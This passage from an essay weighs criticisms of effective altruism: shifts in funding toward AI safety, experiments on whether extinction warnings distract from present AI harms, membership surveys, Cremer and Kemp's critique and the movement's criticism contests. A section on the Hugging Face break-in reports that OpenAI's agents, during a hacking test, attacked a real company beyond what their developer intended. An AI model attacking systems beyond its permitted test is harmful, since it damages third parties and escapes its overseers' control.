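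This is also a guess, but it needs no assumptions about people who don't exist yet. Some of the work would also help people alive now even if no catastrophe happened. MacAskill's example is far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air in rooms and protect people from ordinary respiratory diseases as well as engineered pandemics.

### Where the money goes

Budgets are the simplest test of whether the movement neglects people alive now. Ackermann's figures don't show that it did in 2022. The $260 million she reports for AI was everything Open Philanthropy had directed to the subject since its founding, and GiveWell sent almost three-quarters as much to fight malaria in 2021 alone.

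AI's share has grown a lot since then. Moore estimates that effective giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health, 10% to animal welfare and 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from about 20% the year before. He used an AI model to help make this split and calls it rough. Global health funding did not shrink, at least at GiveWell, which approved $418 million in grants in its 2025 grantmaking year, over 20% more than the year before. Malaria was still its largest area (GiveWell, 2026).

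Totals like these are easy to get wrong. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first reported that funding for AI was displacing funding for global health, but withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied missing figures.

The change is much clearer at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2026 figure is about as much as the foundation directed to all causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). For 2026 it set aside $175 million for programmes that GiveWell recommends, which was more than its previous commitment but half of the $350 million it had given GiveWell in 2022.

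Ackermann's objection describes the largest donor much better now than it did in 2022. It is harder to show that the AI grants took money away from malaria prevention, because the foundation's total is growing and its donors might not have spent the extra money on bed nets. A donor who expects AI to endanger people within a few years would also say that the grants help people alive now.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

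Critics also worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

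The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

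This is fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses, but it doesn't test Gebru's claim that research follows the funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. They can, and apparently most do, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both.

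### "Science fiction" and the Hugging Face break-in

Ackermann wrote that longtermist funds focus on "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". Sceptics could still defend a similar view in 2025, when *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that strategic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately pursues aims its makers did not intend, had not yet appeared, while job losses and concentrated power were already doing harm.

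That became hard to maintain in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI called in Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. Some of the money that Ackermann thought was going to imaginary dangers had therefore paid for people who could help with this break-in.

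The break-in is evidence that AI agents can attack a real company when their developer meant only to test them. Nobody died, and the attack was far from causing human extinction, but a reasonable person could raise their estimate of the danger to people alive now. Calculations about trillions of future people depend on how many people will live and how much a particular grant lowers the chance of losing them. We can't learn either from a break-in at a software company. The incident may even mean that the problem is harder than donors had assumed, so that each dollar buys less safety. Gebru could also cite it to support her own criticism, since the agents belonged to OpenAI, which she had accused of building harmful systems in the name of safety.

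## Is the movement closed to outsiders and to its own critics?

Ackermann's fourth objection is that effective altruists are too alike and that they are punished for disagreeing with each other. These two complaints need separate evidence, because a movement could recruit people from every background and still punish dissent.

### Who the members are

In MIT Technology Review, Ackermann writes that the community was 71% male and 76% white in 2020. She credits the figures to the Centre for Effective Altruism, though the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the survey, *EA Survey 2020*, with the centre's support. Its respondents had a median age of 27, and 8.7% had attended Oxford or Cambridge. Among those living in the US, 11.5% were in the first generation of their family to go to university, compared with 33% of American students in 2011–12. Nobody knows how well the respondents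 represent the movement, because its full membership is unknown.

Ackermann compares these figures with research on American donors. A 2012 report by the W. K. Kellogg Foundation found that Black and Asian-American households gave away a larger share of their income than white households. In 2021, researchers at Indiana University found that 65% of Black, 67% of Hispanic and 74% of white households gave regularly. She concludes that the movement isn't reaching donors of colour. The comparison is loose because it sets American donors to any charity against members of an international movement. But the difference in countries can't explain why men outnumber women in the movement by more than two to one.

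Wise, the community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted the criticism. She told Ackermann that the movement has no hope of solving big problems "with only a small segment of people". She pointed to a mentorship programme for women and nonbinary people, which was expanding to other underrepresented groups. The centre was also helping to hold conferences in more parts of the world. Ackermann thought these efforts were limited, and noted that the centre had just updated its public page on diversity for the first time in two years.

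Rethink Priorities has since repeated the survey, most recently with 2,078 respondents in 2024:

| Survey year | Men | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% |

The share of men has barely changed since 2020, and the small difference could be chance. The white share fell by 6.5 points, from 81.5% in 2020 to 75% in 2024. Ackermann gave the 2020 figure as 76%, but Rethink Priorities now gives it as 81.5%. The fall began before the efforts Wise described, and some of it may reflect who chose to respond, since about 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022. Almost 30% of the 2024 respondents had attended one of the world's 25 top-ranked universities, and 70% leaned left politically.

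### What Cremer and Kemp argue

Kemp is more concerned with how members think. He told Ackermann that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" choose the ideas they like, consciously or not, and that researchers who want promotion or money then learn to "speak that language".

Kemp and Cremer had set out what they thought that ideology was in a 2021 preprint, *Democratising Risk*, which became a book chapter of the same name in 2024. The techno-utopian approach, as they describe it, rests on three beliefs. The first is that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, particularly if people become "posthuman" and live far longer and happier lives. The second is that failing to reach this future would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that humanity has an overwhelming duty to avoid that failure, if necessary by exceptional measures.

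Ackermann summarises the approach as the assumption that developing technology to the maximum is undeniably good. Her summary leaves out the tension that worries Cremer and Kemp. The thinkers who want advanced technology also believe it is the most likely cause of human extinction, yet many of them treat stopping its development as impossible or as a catastrophe in itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable and equal life on Earth without major new technology.

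Cremer and Kemp call this outlook unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their results. Fewer are total utilitarians, and fewer still would also accept transhumanism and strong longtermism. Cremer and Kemp admit that being unpopular doesn't make a view wrong. They also have no worldwide survey on the whole package, so they can only say that it is "likely a rare view". Their stronger point is that if nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to rely on a single one in a field that advises governments.

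Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's definitions are too vague for two researchers to get the same result. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". To apply this definition, a researcher has to decide what the potential is, how much of it must be lost, and how likely and how permanent the loss must be. Ord suggests making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what it should become. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we have decided what it is.

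Estimates of the risk have the same problem. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and journalists often report this as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower event. Martin Rees puts the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one in two. The two may disagree about the dangers, but they are also estimating different things. Cremer and Kemp add that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider weak evidence about existential risk.

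Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from its ethics. For example, virologists and epidemiologists can estimate how likely an engineered virus is to kill everyone without first settling whether the loss of unborn generations makes extinction worse. This would make estimates easier to check, though Cremer and Kemp accept that some overlap would remain. Somebody still has to decide which risks are worth taking to prevent others.

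Cremer and Kemp want researchers to submit policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would discuss them and approve or reject them. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. They also think voters would refuse policies that put their own lives at risk. This protects people alive now better than it protects later generations, who cannot vote and whose interests may conflict with those of the voters.

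One grantmaker replied that the three beliefs matter less than Cremer and Kemp suppose. Someone might want only 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and might value future generations at 1% of the present one. The grantmaker thought this person would still make many of the same practical choices. The arithmetic supports this, since with 80-year lives about 10 trillion people would live in that period, and even at 1% they would count for 12 times as much as everyone alive today. But this person would have no reason to think that halting AI development would be catastrophic, and one of the main points Cremer and Kemp dispute is whether a halt should be an option.

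### How colleagues and funders reacted

Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes with ties to the donors they were writing about. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14 million. Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's institute in Cambridge.

Cremer wrote in her forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), that the paper was the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had ever written. They had reached version 28 after comments from more than 20 reviewers. She wrote that some reviewers told them the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field, and then tried to stop them publishing. These reviewers, often senior scholars, feared that criticising the movement's central figures would cost them funding from bodies such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she and Kemp did not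 know whether the fear was justified.

Cremer and Kemp chose about half of the reviewers of "Democratising Risk" because they expected them to be sceptical, so harsh comments alone are weak evidence that the movement is closed to criticism. Pressure not to publish is more serious, and Cremer said other members of the movement had privately thanked her for a paper they would not have dared to write. This is her account, however, and she named none of the people involved.

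MacAskill replied under the post that it pained him to hear this. He said he had only skimmed the paper, but offered money or other help to anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. A grantmaker named Nick said that publishing such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes in his decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned them about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, was also interested in paying for critiques.

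Other readers criticised the paper. One wrote that Cremer and Kemp took on too much at once, and often asserted that there was a case against the techno-utopian approach without making it. This reader complained that they never gave the argument for "differential technological development", trying to build protective technologies before dangerous ones. The complaint is largely fair. Cremer and Kemp describe the idea and say that nobody has shown it to be more practical than a ban, but they don't show that a worldwide ban would be practical either.

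The same reader thought funders should eventually stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, especially harmful ones. Others objected that funders would then decide which criticisms count as bad.

The grantmakers' promises deserve some weight because they were public, so a critic who later lost funding could quote them. But they can't prove that researchers don't censor themselves. A researcher who fears a funder's reaction may never write a critical paper, and the funder can then truthfully say that it has never punished a critic. The pressure on Cremer and Kemp also came from senior colleagues, who may influence a young researcher's career whatever a foundation promises. And if Kemp is right that funders sometimes unconsciously favour congenial ideas, they could break their promise without knowing it.

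It is just as hard to prove that self-censorship is common. When someone responded to another long critique by asking for examples of suppressed work, its writers answered that they had few because people had not published it. That may be true, but they could have said the same if nobody had suppressed anything. Funders could help by publishing how often known critics win grants, compared with other applicants whose work independent reviewers rate equally highly.

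### Mistakes pages and prizes

Ackermann acknowledges that some leaders invite criticism, and notes that GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism each have a web page called "Our Mistakes". These pages give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. But an organisation will list only what it already considers a mistake, so a funder who prefers the wrong ideas without realising it would not list that error.

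The criticism contest of 2022 went further, because it paid other people to find faults. In *Announcing a contest*, Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) planned to distribute $100,000. They received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Three winners received more than half the money: $25,000 for two pieces on how GiveWell handles uncertainty in its calculations, $20,000 for a review of a forecast about AI, and $20,000 for an essay on population ethics.

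Some winners criticised powerful organisations. One argued that the $200 million Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health. Another listed failures in the Centre for Effective Altruism's own community work, and won even though several judges had links to the centre. At least one entry may change how money is spent. It showed that GiveWell had overlooked how the benefits of deworming might fade over time, and GiveWell replied that correcting this earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

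Criticism of the movement as a whole did less well. One forum user counted only four winners that might make a committed member think less of effective altruism, and none of the four won a top prize. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what kinds of criticism the organisers were telling people they would not reward. The judges gave the post $1,000, though many of them disagreed with it. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, one of the judges suggested two possible reasons why fundamental criticism did less well. It takes about three years to change people's minds, and by then they have forgotten what started the change. The other possible reason was the weakness of the judges.

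The most awkward case is an entry on conflicts of interest. Its author warned that relying on Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement a reason to adopt views that suited him, and said that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably. The entry won no prize, but one judge later listed it among those worth reading and said it raised an important risk. FTX collapsed a few weeks after that.

The critics of the Centre for Effective Altruism, of the evaluator Animal Charity Evaluators and of the movement's hiring all entered the contest under anonymous accounts. People hide their names for many reasons, but this suggests that some critics did not feel safe signing their entries, even with cash prizes on offer.

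The Future Fund had offered far more, with prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI, but it could no longer sponsor them after FTX failed. The criticism contest seems not to have returned either. In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a forum user asked whether there would be more red-teaming prizes, and understood that they had stopped because FTX had paid for them. If so, the movement's main reward for criticism depended on the kind of donor the critics were warning about.

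### What happened to Cremer's reforms

Cremer wanted the movement to break up its largest funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers, make funding decisions transparent, pay for critical work and let more people decide where money goes. The contest briefly paid for critical work. The Future Fund partly met the last demand through regranting, giving other people budgets to distribute. Writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, Cremer welcomed this but said that, as far as she knew, nobody had measured how well it worked. The regranting ended when the fund closed.

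After their 2022 meeting, she sent MacAskill concrete steps for testing her ideas and offered to advise whoever led the work. By her account, he said he was busy and would pass them to his team, and she heard nothing more. She says he later admitted that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. She doesn't put all the blame on him. She thinks her reforms might have encouraged someone to speak up or led fewer people to accept FTX's money, but she doesn't claim they would certainly have prevented the losses.

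Some time after publishing the paper, she wrote that effective altruists had been kind to her and had become more aware of self-censorship. But after FTX's collapse, she said she was "rather sick" of them telling her that she argued in bad faith. When Griffes (2023) shared her Vox essay on the forum, one commenter found some of her concerns very legitimate and hoped she would not give up on the community.

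Torres had a harder time being heard. Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft of *Democratising Risk*, which Cremer joined in December 2020. She says the three parted because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had already published much of the draft. She also admits they considered how readers would react, since many effective altruists had begun to discount anything with Torres's name on it. As far as she recalls, nobody told her to leave Torres out. No funder had asked for this form of self-censorship, but she expected the arguments to get a fairer hearing without Torres's name.

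Both authors have stood by their main argument. Kemp repeated it to Ackermann in 2022, and in the 2024 chapter he and Cremer added that the techno-utopian approach serves elites who contribute to existential risk. Cremer also rejects the complaint that she criticises a movement she doesn't belong to. Effective altruists say they are protecting all of humanity, so she thinks anyone may ask who decides how the money is spent and why those decisions aren't more open.
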